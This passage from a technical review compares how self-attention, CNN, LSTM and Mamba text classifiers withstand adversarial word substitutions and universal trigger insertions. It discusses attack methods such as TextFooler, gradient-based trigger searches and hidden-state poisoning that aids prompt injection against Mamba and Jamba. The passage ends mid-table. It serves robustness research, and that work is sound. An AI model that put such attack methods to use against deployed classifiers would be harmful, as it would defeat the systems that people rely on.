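Hsieh and colleagues contrast this with recurrent networks, where changing one word changes every later state. They also measured the networks' internal vectors before and after a one-word attack on sentiment classifiers. On average, the vectors changed by 83% of their original length in the LSTM and by 56% in BERT. The attack picks its edit separately for each model, so these figures do not come from the same edits.

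### Several layers, whole words and clustered vectors

The theorem covers only attention scores. Even if all the scores stayed the same, changing a word would still change its value vector, which contributes to every other word's new vector in proportion to the attention the changed word receives. All the inputs to the second layer would therefore change. Hsieh and colleagues saw this in BERT, where the change affected few positions after the first layer and gradually spread to the whole text in later layers.

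The constant C may also be large. Measurements on pre-trained BERT and GPT-2 in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) imply that C is at least of the order of 100 to 1,000 once the inputs are rescaled to length 1. With C = 100, d = 768 and a change as long as the word vector, the theorem allows an expected change of up to 3.6 in a score. Adding 3.6 to a word's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 37. Scores may change much less in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

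A universal adversarial text also adds whole words instead of slightly changing existing ones. Suppose a text has 19 words with equal attention scores. An inserted word with the same score receives 5% of each word's attention, but one that scores 3 points higher receives 51%. Attackers look for such high-scoring words, so the average over random vectors is a poor guide to what they will find. If 20,000 candidate words had random vectors, the highest-scoring one for any given word in the text would be about four standard deviations above the mean.

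Uniformly distributed vectors would still offer some protection. The words of a text would point in all directions, so an inserted word that attracted some of them would repel others. If the words share a common direction, one inserted word can attract most of them at once. The proof can be extended to this case by replacing 1/d with λ, the share of the vectors' average squared length that lies along their most heavily used direction:

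E |s′ᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ| ≤ Cδ √λ

If one direction accounts for 10% of the squared length, √λ is 0.32 regardless of how many dimensions the embedding has. That is more than five times the factor for an embedding with 300 uniform dimensions and almost nine times the factor for one with 768.

Real word vectors are clearly not uniformly distributed. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) linked each of 50,000 words to its nearest neighbours within a distance limit, using static vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. Chains of these links joined 19,122 words into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", while 24,389 words had no neighbours within that limit. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere would instead all be about equally far apart. Each layer of BERT normalises its vectors, which Castin and colleagues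 point out places them on an ellipsoid whose centre need not be at zero.

Neither observation gives a value for λ, and Hsieh and colleagues did not measure how their embeddings were distributed. The formula suggests that clustering of embeddings along a few directions (anisotropy) makes self-attention easier to attack, but this is an inference, not an experimental result.

La Malfa and colleagues found that larger embeddings made CNNs on SST less robust, although the theorem might also suggest the opposite. With embeddings trained on the task, the certified radius, as a share of the embedding's width, fell from 0.278 with 5 dimensions to 0.023 with 25 and 0.002 with 100. With GloVe, it fell from 0.007 with 50 dimensions to 0.002 with 100. These figures do not refute the theorem, because they concern another architecture and the worst direction rather than a random one. The trend may not hold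 for attacks with real words. La Malfa and colleagues report that it does, but on one news dataset their search for replacement words succeeded slightly less often with 100 GloVe dimensions than with 50 (89.7% against 96.5%).

### The worst case for attention

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If it is small, a small change in the input cannot change the output much. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, note that this constant for a convolutional network is at most the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, given the usual non-linear functions. They prove that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

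The proof is easiest to follow with one-dimensional word vectors. Suppose three words are at −R, 0 and R, and the attention matrices are all 1. The middle word has a score of 0 with every word, so it attends to all three equally and its new value is their average, 0. If it moves slightly towards R, its attention shifts towards the word at R and away from the one at −R. Near 0, its new value changes (2R² + 1)/3 times as fast as its original value, which is 1 for R = 1 and 67 for R = 10. This rate grows without limit as R increases.

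This result is compatible with Hsieh and colleagues' theorem, though the two seem to conflict. The rate that grows without limit measures a word's effect on its own new vector, while their theorem covers the attention from other words to that word. Their theorem also gives an average over random inputs, whereas a Lipschitz constant describes the worst input.

Real inputs are limited in size because, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) observes, a model has finitely many possible inputs. Normalisation also keeps the vectors within a fixed range. For such inputs, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant grows at most with the square root of the text's length n, and they construct inputs that reach this rate. On real text, including AG News, they observed growth of about n^(1/4) in BERT, so a text 16 times as long would make a layer about twice as sensitive.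 In pre-trained GPT-2, the constant could grow faster than √n.

Castin and colleagues' analysis of the √n bound also shows how self-attention can lose the protection of averaging. Sensitivity reaches this rate when a fixed share of all the words attend to one word. Suppose a text has 100 words, the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged, and one word's vector moves by a distance ε while the attention weights stay fixed. The average of the output vectors moves by ε/100 if all the words attend evenly to each other, and by the full ε if they all attend only to the changed word. Self-attention can therefore behave like an average or almost like max-pooling, depending on its weights. An effective universal adversarial text might consist of words that attract attention in this way, although Castin and colleagues did not test any such texts.

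Lipschitz constants normally compare texts of equal length, so they do not directly cover insertions. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance needed to move one collection of points onto another and also works for texts of different lengths. Unbounded inputs remain a problem. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes standard attention as Lipschitz only locally, with bounds that grow with the text's length and the size of its vectors.

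### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification tries to prove that no change within given limits can alter a classifier's label. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first such method for Transformers, the family of self-attention networks that includes BERT. They let one word's vector move in any direction and calculated a radius within which the label certainly stays the same. They also searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that would change the label. The averages over ten test texts per dataset were:

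| Self-attention layers | Yelp: certified radius | Yelp: nearest harmful word | SST: certified radius | SST: nearest harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

On Yelp, the three-layer network's certified radius is less than a sixth of the one-layer network's, but the nearest harmful word is no closer. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the certification method, whose estimates become looser with every layer, so a low certified radius is weak evidence that a deep network is vulnerable.

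Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, avoided this problem by calculating the smallest harmful change exactly, which is feasible only for very small networks. They replaced softmax with a simpler function and tested the networks on predicting from driving data whether a car would leave its lane. They compared five Transformers with five plain feed-forward networks of similar size, on 20 data points each. The plain networks were robust in all 100 tests and the Transformers in 69, even though the Transformers were generally more accurate. This counts against the idea that self-attention is always more robust, but it does not rank the three text encoders, since they tested neither a CNN nor an LSTM.

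Jia and colleagues compared text encoders more directly. They allowed an attacker to replace every word of an IMDB review with a similar one, which gives a typical review about 10³¹ possible versions. To cover them all, they calculated the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take, layer by layer. This gives a certified accuracy, the share of reviews that the model provably labels correctly in every version. They also ran a search for harmful versions, so the true accuracy lies between the two results. All three models averaged over the words before the output layer, and the bag-of-words model had no other encoder. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

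| Encoder | Ordinary training: under attack | Ordinary training: certified | Robust training: under attack | Robust training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 9.6 | 0.8 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| CNN | 7.9 | 0.1 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |

Robust training, which adds the worst-case loss to the usual one, made far more difference than the choice of encoder. After ordinary training, the attack succeeded almost equally against all three models. Averaging gave little protection because the attacker could change many words at once. After robust training, the LSTM did worst. Jia and colleagues warn that their limits may be loose for recurrent networks, which could weaken both the training and the certificate. On SNLI, a model with attention did no better under attack than a bag of words (73.7% against 75.0%).

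The embeddings also affected what they could prove. Using GloVe vectors directly, they could not train a CNN to a certified accuracy above 52.2%. To do better, they had to add a trained layer that rearranged the vectors so that similar words fell within a smaller range. This result may reflect the method of proof more than the model's vulnerability to attacks, but it shows that frozen pre-trained vectors can limit the robustness a developer can guarantee.

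### Disturbing attention directly

Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, interfered with BERT's attention without changing the text. They blocked about 1% of the word-to-word connections in the most influential attention heads. This made between 98.9% and 100% of BERT's correct answers wrong on three multiple-choice tests of reasoning and comprehension, but only 27.4% of its correct labels on SST-2.

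Text length does not explain the difference. Short texts have fewer connections to block, but on HellaSwag, one of the reasoning tests, the attack still succeeded in 92.5% of cases when it blocked about as many connections as on SST-2. The models' confidence may matter more, since BERT was right on 93.9% of the SST-2 sentences but only 39.6% of the HellaSwag questions, and uncertain answers are easier to change. Liong and colleagues suggest that sentiment classification relies on keywords and therefore less on attention.

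If they are right, stable attention scores can explain only part of BERT's robustness in sentiment classification. The rest would have to come from other sources, such as the word vectors, later layers or pre-training. The experiment does not measure how vulnerable BERT is to adversarial texts, though, because an attacker who can only edit text cannot block connections.

### State-space models

State-space models are a newer recurrent design, and Mamba is the best-known example for language. In the basic version, the state changes at every step according to

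state(new) = A × state(old) + B × input

so an input's influence after k further steps depends on the matrix A multiplied by itself k times. If A shrinks the state by 10% at each step, 0.5% of the influence remains after 50 steps. If A enlarges it by 10%, the influence grows 117-fold. Mamba also lets the current input affect the update, much as gates do in an LSTM.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) derives a bound on adversarial error that can grow exponentially with input length, and concludes that stability is critical for robustness. But a more stable state does not guarantee a more robust output. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) describes a training penalty that kept Mamba's internal states smaller under all the disturbances tested without changing the forecasting error, because the rest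 of the network had already absorbed much of the disturbance.

Direct comparisons with Transformers are still weak. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), an adversarial change to the inputs raised Mamba's squared error 17-fold, while the Transformer's nearly doubled. But neither model had real skill at predicting financial returns, so the paper does not rank their robustness.

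For language, *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) introduces short inserted texts that overwrite the model's state, erasing information from earlier words. Similar texts also made Jamba, which combines Mamba layers with self-attention, more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. A few inserted words can therefore displace the rest of the text from a recurrent state, much as they can from a max-pooled feature, and adding self-attention layers does not necessarily prevent this.

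## Experiments that swap architecture and embeddings under universal attack

The encoders' formulas limit what an inserted word can do, but we can't tell from them how often a real attack succeeds. Li and colleagues measured this in 2021 by training every combination of three encoders and four kinds of embedding on each of SST-2, Yelp and AG News. They attacked all 36 classifiers with the same three searches, so they could compare classifiers that differ only in the encoder or only in the embedding.

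### Thirty-six classifiers

The encoders were a two-layer LSTM, a CNN that summarises a text in 24 pooled features, and a single self-attention layer with five heads. Each took its word vectors from a randomly initialised table, GloVe, fastText, or the last layer of BERT.

Li and colleagues froze GloVe, fastText and BERT so that they would contain no information from the labelled examples. Everything these classifiers learned from the labels is therefore in the encoder and the output layer.

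Freezing the GloVe vectors complicates the comparison with random embeddings. Random vectors carry no information about words, so training presumably adjusted them. Switching from random vectors to GloVe therefore changes both the vectors' initial values and whether training can update them. Frozen random vectors would have separated the two effects, but Li and colleagues did not test them.

The BERT classifiers also had a different vocabulary, with about 23,000 whole words. For the other classifiers, Li and colleagues built the vocabulary from the training data, which gave 17,356 words for SST-2, 114,068 for AG News and 746,663 for Yelp. An attacker therefore had far fewer candidate words with BERT on Yelp but about a third more on SST-2. BERT lowered the attack success rate on both datasets, so the number of candidates is probably not the main reason for the drop.

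The attacks put three words in front of each text. The target class was "negative" for SST-2 and Yelp and "Business" for AG News. Li and colleagues barred sentiment words and used only test texts of more than ten words. They counted how many texts from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class.

### Searching from a single text

One of the three searches, which Li and colleagues call the baseline, was the linear score with batches of real texts, as Wallace and colleagues had used it. Li and colleagues designed the other two to work from any single text that does not belong to the target class. They note that an attacker could write this text by hand, but in their experiments they used the first suitable one from the test data.

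To make positive reviews look negative, for example, the search puts the current attack words in front of one positive review and looks up all the word vectors, which form a grid e. Relying on a single gradient at e would be risky, because a network's output can change sharply after a tiny change in the input. The search therefore averages the gradients at ten altered copies of e, then ranks the vocabulary with the linear score as usual. It repeats these steps for at most ten rounds and stops early if the loss has not fallen for more than three rounds.

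The two searches differ in how they make the copies. Both techniques come from research on explaining a network's predictions:

noise: eₖ = e + ηₖ, where each number in ηₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01

path: eₖ = (k/10) × e, for k = 1, 2, …, 10

The noisy copies stay close to the original review. The path copies lie on a straight line from zero to the review, so every word vector in the first copy is a tenth of its original length, and the last copy is the review itself. The altered copies don't need to match real words, because the search uses them only to compute gradients.

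The baseline had some success against 33 of the 36 classifiers. In 31 of those 33, the better of the two single-text searches reached at least half the baseline's success rate. On SST-2, 16 of the 21 attack words that Li and colleagues compared matched the baseline's, which they take as a sign that the weakness is inherent in the models. The overlap was small on the other datasets, with two of six words on AG News and one of eight on Yelp. They suspect this is due to the larger vocabularies.

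The two clear failures were against CNNs on Yelp:

| Embedding of the CNN | Baseline | Noise | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| GloVe | 0.91 | 0 | 0.37 |
| fastText | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 |
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues describe both searches as having low success rates here, but the path search worked almost perfectly with fastText. They do not explain the failures. One possible cause is max-pooling, which gives the inserted words a gradient only if they belong to the word group with the highest value for at least one filter. If every group is equally likely to have the highest value, there is a 62% chance that the inserted words set none of the 24 features in a 150-word review, compared with 1% in a 17-word review. When they set none, the gradient is zero and the linear score cannot rank the candidates.

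The altered copies would not help much, because such small noise rarely changes which group has the highest value, and shrinking all the vectors by the same factor does not change the groups' order. A batch of different reviews will usually include some in which the inserted words set a feature. This would explain why a single text is a poor starting point for a CNN on long reviews, but not why the noise search also scored 0 against two CNNs on SST-2, where the texts are short.

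### Searching without any text

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, used no real texts to build their attack. They first used the network to create artificial texts, starting from "the the … the" and swapping in words, chosen with the linear score, until the classifier was as confident as possible in one class. They call the result a "class impression". One for the positive class begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". They made 300 of these for SST by varying the length and the starting words, then ran Wallace and colleagues' search on them instead of on 900 real reviews.

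The artificial texts worked about as well as real ones. Against a bidirectional LSTM with word2vec vectors, three words found using either kind of text lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 8.1% with artificial texts and 7.9% with real ones. On SNLI, both kinds of text yielded the word "nobody", which lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.06%.

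The attack on positive reviews was "useless endurance useless". Singla and colleagues had used a list to remove sentiment words, but "useless" evidently remained. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a real change in the reviews' sentiment.

Singla and colleagues also attacked ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on paraphrase recognition. Accuracy fell from 95% to 45% on one class and from 80.9% to 61.6% on the other. They describe both reductions as more than 70%, which these figures do not support.

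MINIMAL shows that the network's weights contain enough information to build an attack. Class impressions may not be necessary, though, since Li and colleagues found that one ordinary text is enough and that the impressions just speed up the search. MINIMAL's results also don't show which encoder is weakest. On SNLI, Singla and colleagues tested two architectures with GloVe vectors, but they searched for attack words on only one and then tried the same words on the other.

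### Success rates for each combination

The baseline search gave the following success rates, where 1.00 means that the classifier assigned every tested text to the target class:

| Dataset | Encoder | Random | GloVe | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | LSTM | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| SST-2 | CNN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| SST-2 | Self-attention | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
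| Yelp | LSTM | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Yelp | CNN | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | Self-attention | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| AG News | LSTM | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| AG News | CNN | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| AG News | Self-attention | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

With random embeddings, the CNN was the most vulnerable encoder on every dataset and self-attention was the least. The CNN's result fits the earlier max-pooling calculation, in which the rest of the text cannot lower a feature that an inserted phrase has raised.

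With GloVe or fastText embeddings, self-attention classifiers lost their robustness advantage on sentiment. The attack succeeded against them on at least 97% of reviews, about as often as against the CNNs and more often than against the LSTMs. On AG News, its success rate against self-attention classifiers was at most 10%. Li and colleagues conclude that self-attention models are more robust than CNNs and LSTMs, but with static embeddings this holds only on AG News.

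Static embeddings may separate topics better than sentiments, which could explain the difference between the tasks. "Good" and "bad" have similar vectors, so an encoder on top of a frozen table has to amplify small differences between them, which could also make it more sensitive to inserted words. Words about football and finance have quite different vectors, so a topic classifier needs less amplification. Nobody has tested this explanation. Clustering of the vectors weakens the theorem about stable attention scores, but it would not by itself explain why the same tables did so little harm on AG News.

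BERT lowered the attack's success rate compared with random embeddings in all nine combinations of encoder and dataset, and the rate with BERT was never higher than with GloVe or fastText. The CNN changed most, from 1.00 with random embeddings to 0.25, 0.24 and 0.04 with BERT on the three datasets. The vulnerability of a max-pooling classifier therefore depends on its embeddings. BERT's vectors depend on the context, so the same three words produce different feature values in different reviews, which may make a universal attack harder.

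Excluding BERT, the encoder made more difference than the embedding. For a given dataset and embedding, the rates for the most and least vulnerable encoders differed by an average of 0.61. For a given dataset and encoder, the highest and lowest rates among random vectors, GloVe and fastText differed by an average of 0.28. Self-attention on the two sentiment datasets accounted for more than half of the embedding's effect.

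The LSTM's results are less consistent. Under the baseline search, GloVe made the LSTM less vulnerable on SST-2 and more vulnerable on Yelp, and made no difference on AG News. The increase on Yelp depends on which search is used. With random embeddings, the baseline succeeded on 55% of Yelp reviews. The path search succeeded on all of them, while the best search against the GloVe version reached 89%.

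A failed attack may only reflect a poor search, so the highest of the three rates is a better estimate of vulnerability than the baseline alone. By that measure, GloVe slightly reduces the LSTM's vulnerability on Yelp, and the rate for self-attention with fastText on AG News rises from 0.10 to 0.38. The average gaps become 0.59 for encoders and 0.32 for embeddings, so the encoder still matters more.

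### Were the classifiers fully trained?

Li and colleagues do not report the classifiers' accuracy without an attack. This is a serious omission because a classifier that has learned little may respond weakly to every word, including the attacker's, and so appear robust.

Each classifier was trained for at most five passes through the data, with 64 texts per update and a learning rate of 0.00005. SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences, according to *Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021). That allows about 540 updates, compared with about 9,400 for AG News and 44,000 for Yelp. The training method, Adam, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so 540 updates would move it by at most about 0.03. The classifiers with random embeddings had to learn everything about the words during training,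 so they may well have been undertrained on SST-2, though this is much less likely on Yelp.

For self-attention with random embeddings on SST-2, all three searches had a success rate of exactly 0.43. The searches may have found the same words, or the classifier may have mislabelled 43% of positive reviews regardless of the attack, since the success rate includes ordinary mistakes. In the second case, the rise to 1.00 with GloVe would exaggerate the harm done by the pre-trained embeddings. The LSTM's rates on AG News were also identical across the searches, at 0.30 with random embeddings and 0.20 with fastText.

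Some of the zeros are puzzling too. The SST-2 classifier that Wallace and colleagues built with word2vec was 86.4% accurate. A similar classifier should label more than one in ten positive reviews negative even when an attack has no effect. Yet the noise search scored 0 against two of the CNNs on SST-2. Perhaps its words pushed every review towards "positive", which is plausible for a network with only 24 features. Li and colleagues may also have tested few texts, or only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. They do not say how many they tested.

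A control with no attack and another with harmless added words would have resolved much of this. Liu and colleagues included both controls in their 2026 tests of universal suffixes, and neither changed the decision on any of 264 documents.

### One run and one target

Li and colleagues report a single rate for each classifier and search, without repeated runs, but results on small datasets can vary noticeably between runs. In two experiments in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, the same kind of attack on negative SST reviews reduced accuracy to 9.3% in one and 3.0% in the other. A difference of 0.10, such as the one between the LSTMs with random and GloVe vectors on SST-2, could therefore be due to chance.

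Published results for LSTMs vary even more. Zhang and colleagues ran the search of Wallace and colleagues against a bidirectional LSTM with GloVe vectors, using only reviews that it had labelled correctly. Their result and several others for positive SST reviews are shown below, with accuracies under attack converted to success rates:

| Study | Classifier | Inserted words | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
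| Li and colleagues | Two-layer LSTM, GloVe | 3 | 43% |
| Li and colleagues | Two-layer LSTM, fastText | 3 | 85% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Bidirectional LSTM | 3 | 71% |
| Song and colleagues | Two-layer LSTM | 3 | 81% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bidirectional LSTM, GloVe | 6 | 89% |
| Singla and colleagues | Bidirectional LSTM, word2vec | 3 | 90% |

The GloVe classifier of Li and colleagues has by far the lowest attack success rate, although these classifiers differ in several ways and some of the attacks include sentiment words. Song and colleagues also attacked a two-layer LSTM with three words, none of them sentiment words, and succeeded almost twice as often. The low rate is therefore more likely to come from the training or the search than from a general strength of LSTMs.

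The position of the attack words could also affect the ranking of the encoders. Li and colleagues placed them only at the front of the text, and their LSTM summarises a text by its last output. Behjati and colleagues showed that moving the words to the other end can change which of two LSTMs is more robust.

Another limitation is that each dataset had only one target class. Behjati and colleagues found Business a much harder target than Sci/Tech for their plain LSTM. Similarly, Singla and colleagues found that on SNLI, one word reduced accuracy on entailment pairs almost to zero, while the words they tried on contradiction pairs mostly reduced it only from 79% to about 65%. The LSTM's low rates on AG News may therefore reflect the choice of Business. But that choice can't explain the gap between self-attention and the CNN, because both had the same target.

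### Other tests of the same encoders

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) crosses encoders and embeddings in a similar way, but it uses separate edits for each text and measures how well attacks transfer between models. Other studies provide evidence on particular encoders.

The evidence is strongest for CNNs. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) attacked a CNN with GloVe vectors and 450 pooled features, almost 19 times as many as Li and colleagues used. Inserting two words reduced accuracy on MR and SST to between 0.2% and 2.8%, whichever label was the target. A small number of features therefore does not explain the weakness of CNNs. However, Le and colleagues allowed sentiment words such as "charming", which makes the attack easier.

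Their second test avoids that problem. They trained a CNN that recognised fake news with 75% accuracy, then added three words to the end of each article. Accuracy fell to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. News articles are usually much longer than the sentences in MR and SST, so this supports the prediction that longer texts do not dilute the attack on a max-pooling network.

The results for BERT are less clear. In *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, Peng, He and colleagues (2024) ran Wallace and colleagues' search against recurrent, convolutional and BERT classifiers that contained planted decoy words. On three datasets, BERT kept an accuracy of 53% to 85% while the recurrent and convolutional classifiers fell below 10%, but on SST BERT dropped to 0%. The drop is strange because MR, one of the three datasets, consists of almost the same film reviews as SST. The decoys may have affected the results,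 which are therefore weak evidence about ordinary BERT classifiers.

Embedding size may also affect vulnerability. The smaller BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, while static vectors usually have about 300. Li and colleagues do not give the size of their random vectors. In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) found that per-example attacks work well only on classifiers with the same embedding size as the one the attacker used. That finding concerns transfer, so it does not show whether larger embeddings make a classifier easier to attack directly.

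A weak search can also make BERT look more robust than it is. *Less is More* (2023) compares three per-example attacks on IMDB reviews. Two of them left BERT with accuracies of 35% and 36%, compared with 2% to 8% for a CNN and an LSTM. The third, which sends more queries to the classifier, left BERT with 3.5%, close to the CNN's 2.0% and the LSTM's 0.9%. The low success rates of attacks on BERT in the experiments of Li and colleagues may also be partly due to the search, which has to use a linear approximation to estimate a new word's effect through all of BERT's layers.

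## Experiments that edit one text at a time

A per-example attack can tailor its edits to each text, so it is less likely than a universal attack to fail just because the search was weak. These attacks usually replace words with near-synonyms, which should leave the correct label unchanged. Experiments with per-example attacks cover a wider range of classifiers, including language models with billions of weights, than experiments with universal attacks do.

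### How the attacks choose words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became a standard attack of this kind. It needs only the probabilities that the classifier outputs. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

importance(w) = P(correct label | x) − P(correct label | x without w)

If the deletion alone changes the label, the score also includes the rise in the probability of the new label.

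Suppose a classifier gives the review "visually imaginative and thoroughly delightful" a 0.97 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.71 without "delightful" and 0.88 without "imaginative". TextFooler scores the two words by these falls, 0.26 and 0.09, so it starts with "delightful". It takes the 50 nearest words in an embedding table designed for finding synonyms, and removes those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 or a different part of speech. It tries each remaining word in the review and discards any that changes the meaning of the whole text too much, as measured by a separate network. If any of the remaining words flip the label, it uses the one that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise it keeps the word that lowers the probability most and moves on to "imaginative".

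The attack is much weaker without the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Tests that don't search for the most damaging edits can therefore make a classifier look much safer than it is. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a spam filter based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, mostly withstood mild substitutions, changes in spacing and an added harmless phrase, but the experiment used a fixed set of edits without such a search.

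TextFooler searches greedily, settling on one replacement before considering the next word. A genetic search instead keeps a population of edited copies of the text, selects those that bring the classifier closest to the wrong label, combines their edits and adds new random ones. It can find replacements that work only in combination, but usually needs many more queries. Attacks also differ in where they get candidate replacements. *BAE* (2020) hides a word and has BERT predict what could fill the gap. These candidates fit the sentence well but need not be synonyms of the original word, since "good" and "bad" often fit the same gap.

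### Separating self-attention from pre-training

Hsieh and colleagues supplemented their theorem about attention scores with experiments on Yelp reviews. They attacked a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer on top, a fine-tuned BERT, and a three-layer BERT trained on the reviews without pre-training. The small BERT makes it possible to separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training, because it differs from the LSTM in architecture but neither model has language-model pre-training. The comparison between the two BERTs is less clean, since the full one has nine more layers as well as pre-training.

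Every attack replaced a single word. The synonym attack tried the synonyms of each word in turn. The attention attacks picked the word with the highest or lowest attention score and tried random words in its place. The greedy attack blanked out each word to find the most influential one, then tried words from the whole vocabulary there. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | LSTM | Small BERT, no pre-training | BERT |
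|---|---|---|---|
| Random word at a random place | 1.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Synonym list | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Least attended word | 16 | 32 | 11 |
| Most attended word | 62 | 35 | 17 |
| Greedy | 79 | 53 | 52 |

The rates come from 100 texts that all three models had labelled correctly, so each rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, except those for the random attack, which Hsieh and colleagues repeated 100,000 times. The standard error of the difference between two rates is up to 7 points, or somewhat less if the models tend to fail on the same texts.

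Changing the architecture lowered the success rate of the synonym attack by 12 points, and pre-training lowered it by another 9. Each of these reductions is about two standard errors. For the greedy attack, the architecture accounts for a reduction of 26 points and pre-training for 1. Pre-training may help mainly against synonyms because it teaches the network which words are used in similar ways, including words that are rare in the reviews. This knowledge helps little when the attacker can insert any word.

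The attack on the least attended word succeeded twice as often against the small BERT as against the LSTM, a difference of 2.7 standard errors. This contradicts Hsieh and colleagues' claim that both self-attention models were more robust than the LSTM under every kind of attack. Their summary of the attention attacks leaves out this result because it gives only the best attack on each model.

The attention scores also play different roles in these models. In the LSTM classifier, they directly set how much each word contributes to the summary vector. For BERT, Hsieh and colleagues averaged the scores of the twelve heads in the first layer, which is followed by eleven more layers. When they used the last layer's scores instead, an attack on the most attended word succeeded less than 10% of the time. The gap between 62% and 17% therefore partly reflects how well the scores identify the important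 word.

Stable attention scores did not always protect BERT either. In one example, the attack changed "I truly enjoyed my visit here" to "I truly jammed my visit here". None of BERT's attention scores moved by more than 0.01, but its prediction changed from positive to negative. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only the attention scores.

The comparison has other weak points. The models differed in accuracy (90.7% for the LSTM, 87.3% for the small BERT and 93.7% for the full one), and Hsieh and colleagues do not say whether the LSTM started from pre-trained word vectors. If it did, the first step changed the architecture and also removed one kind of pre-training.

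Hsieh and colleagues repeated the attacks on MultiNLI, which has the same task as SNLI but draws its sentences from more kinds of text. The small BERT never became accurate enough to include, so these results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training. The greedy attack succeeded on 95% of the pairs against the LSTM and 75% against BERT, while the attack on the most attended word succeeded on 78% and 54%. The differences for the synonym attack (63% and 56%) and the attack on the least attended word (57% and 53%) could easily be due to chance. A Transformer also withstood attacks better than an LSTM in machine translation, but the researchers trained that LSTM themselves and took the Transformer ready-made from a software library.

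### How many of the successes were real errors

If an edit changes the correct label, a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. Hsieh and colleagues edited Yelp reviews with a version of the greedy attack that gives priority to replacements with little effect on the network's representation of the sentence, then had three crowdworkers label each edited review. Guessing would match the original label about 50% of the time, and the crowdworkers' responses matched it only 52.1% of the time for reviews edited to fool the LSTM and 68.8% for those edited to fool BERT.

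This weakens the comparison between the two models. The attack succeeded on 78% of the reviews for the LSTM and 50% for BERT. If we count only the share of successes on which raters kept the label, the rates drop to about 41% and 34%, and most of BERT's advantage disappears. The calculation is rough because people also disagree about unedited reviews, and Hsieh and colleagues give no figure for those. They did not have the small BERT's texts rated.

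In one MultiNLI example, the attack changed "Yes, I know", which contradicts "No, I don't know", to "Yes, I renovated". BERT then classified the two sentences as neither contradicting nor entailing each other, which is arguably correct.

TextFooler limits its edits more strictly and did better in a similar check. Jin and colleagues found that human labels for the original and edited texts agreed for 92% of MR reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs, and that raters considered most edited texts similar in meaning to the originals. However, *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four substitution attacks on BERT and concluded that 96% to 99% of the edited texts did not preserve the original meaning.

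The difference probably comes from what the raters saw. Hauser and colleagues had people judge individual replacements, then calculated the probability that a whole text keeps its meaning, which falls quickly as replacements are added. If half of all replacements are acceptable, only one in 32 texts with five replacements has no bad ones. A reader of the whole review may not mind a bad replacement, and a changed detail often leaves the correct label the same. TextFooler's high success rates are therefore better evidence that classifiers mislabel texts than that true synonyms cause the errors. Hauser and colleagues also reduced the success rates to below 5% by adding similar edits to the training data and further processing the inputs, so training data has a large influence on this vulnerability.

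### CNNs and LSTMs with the same word vectors

Jin and colleagues attacked a CNN, a bidirectional LSTM and a fine-tuned BERT with TextFooler, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives the accuracy under attack, in per cent, with the average share of words changed in brackets:

| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
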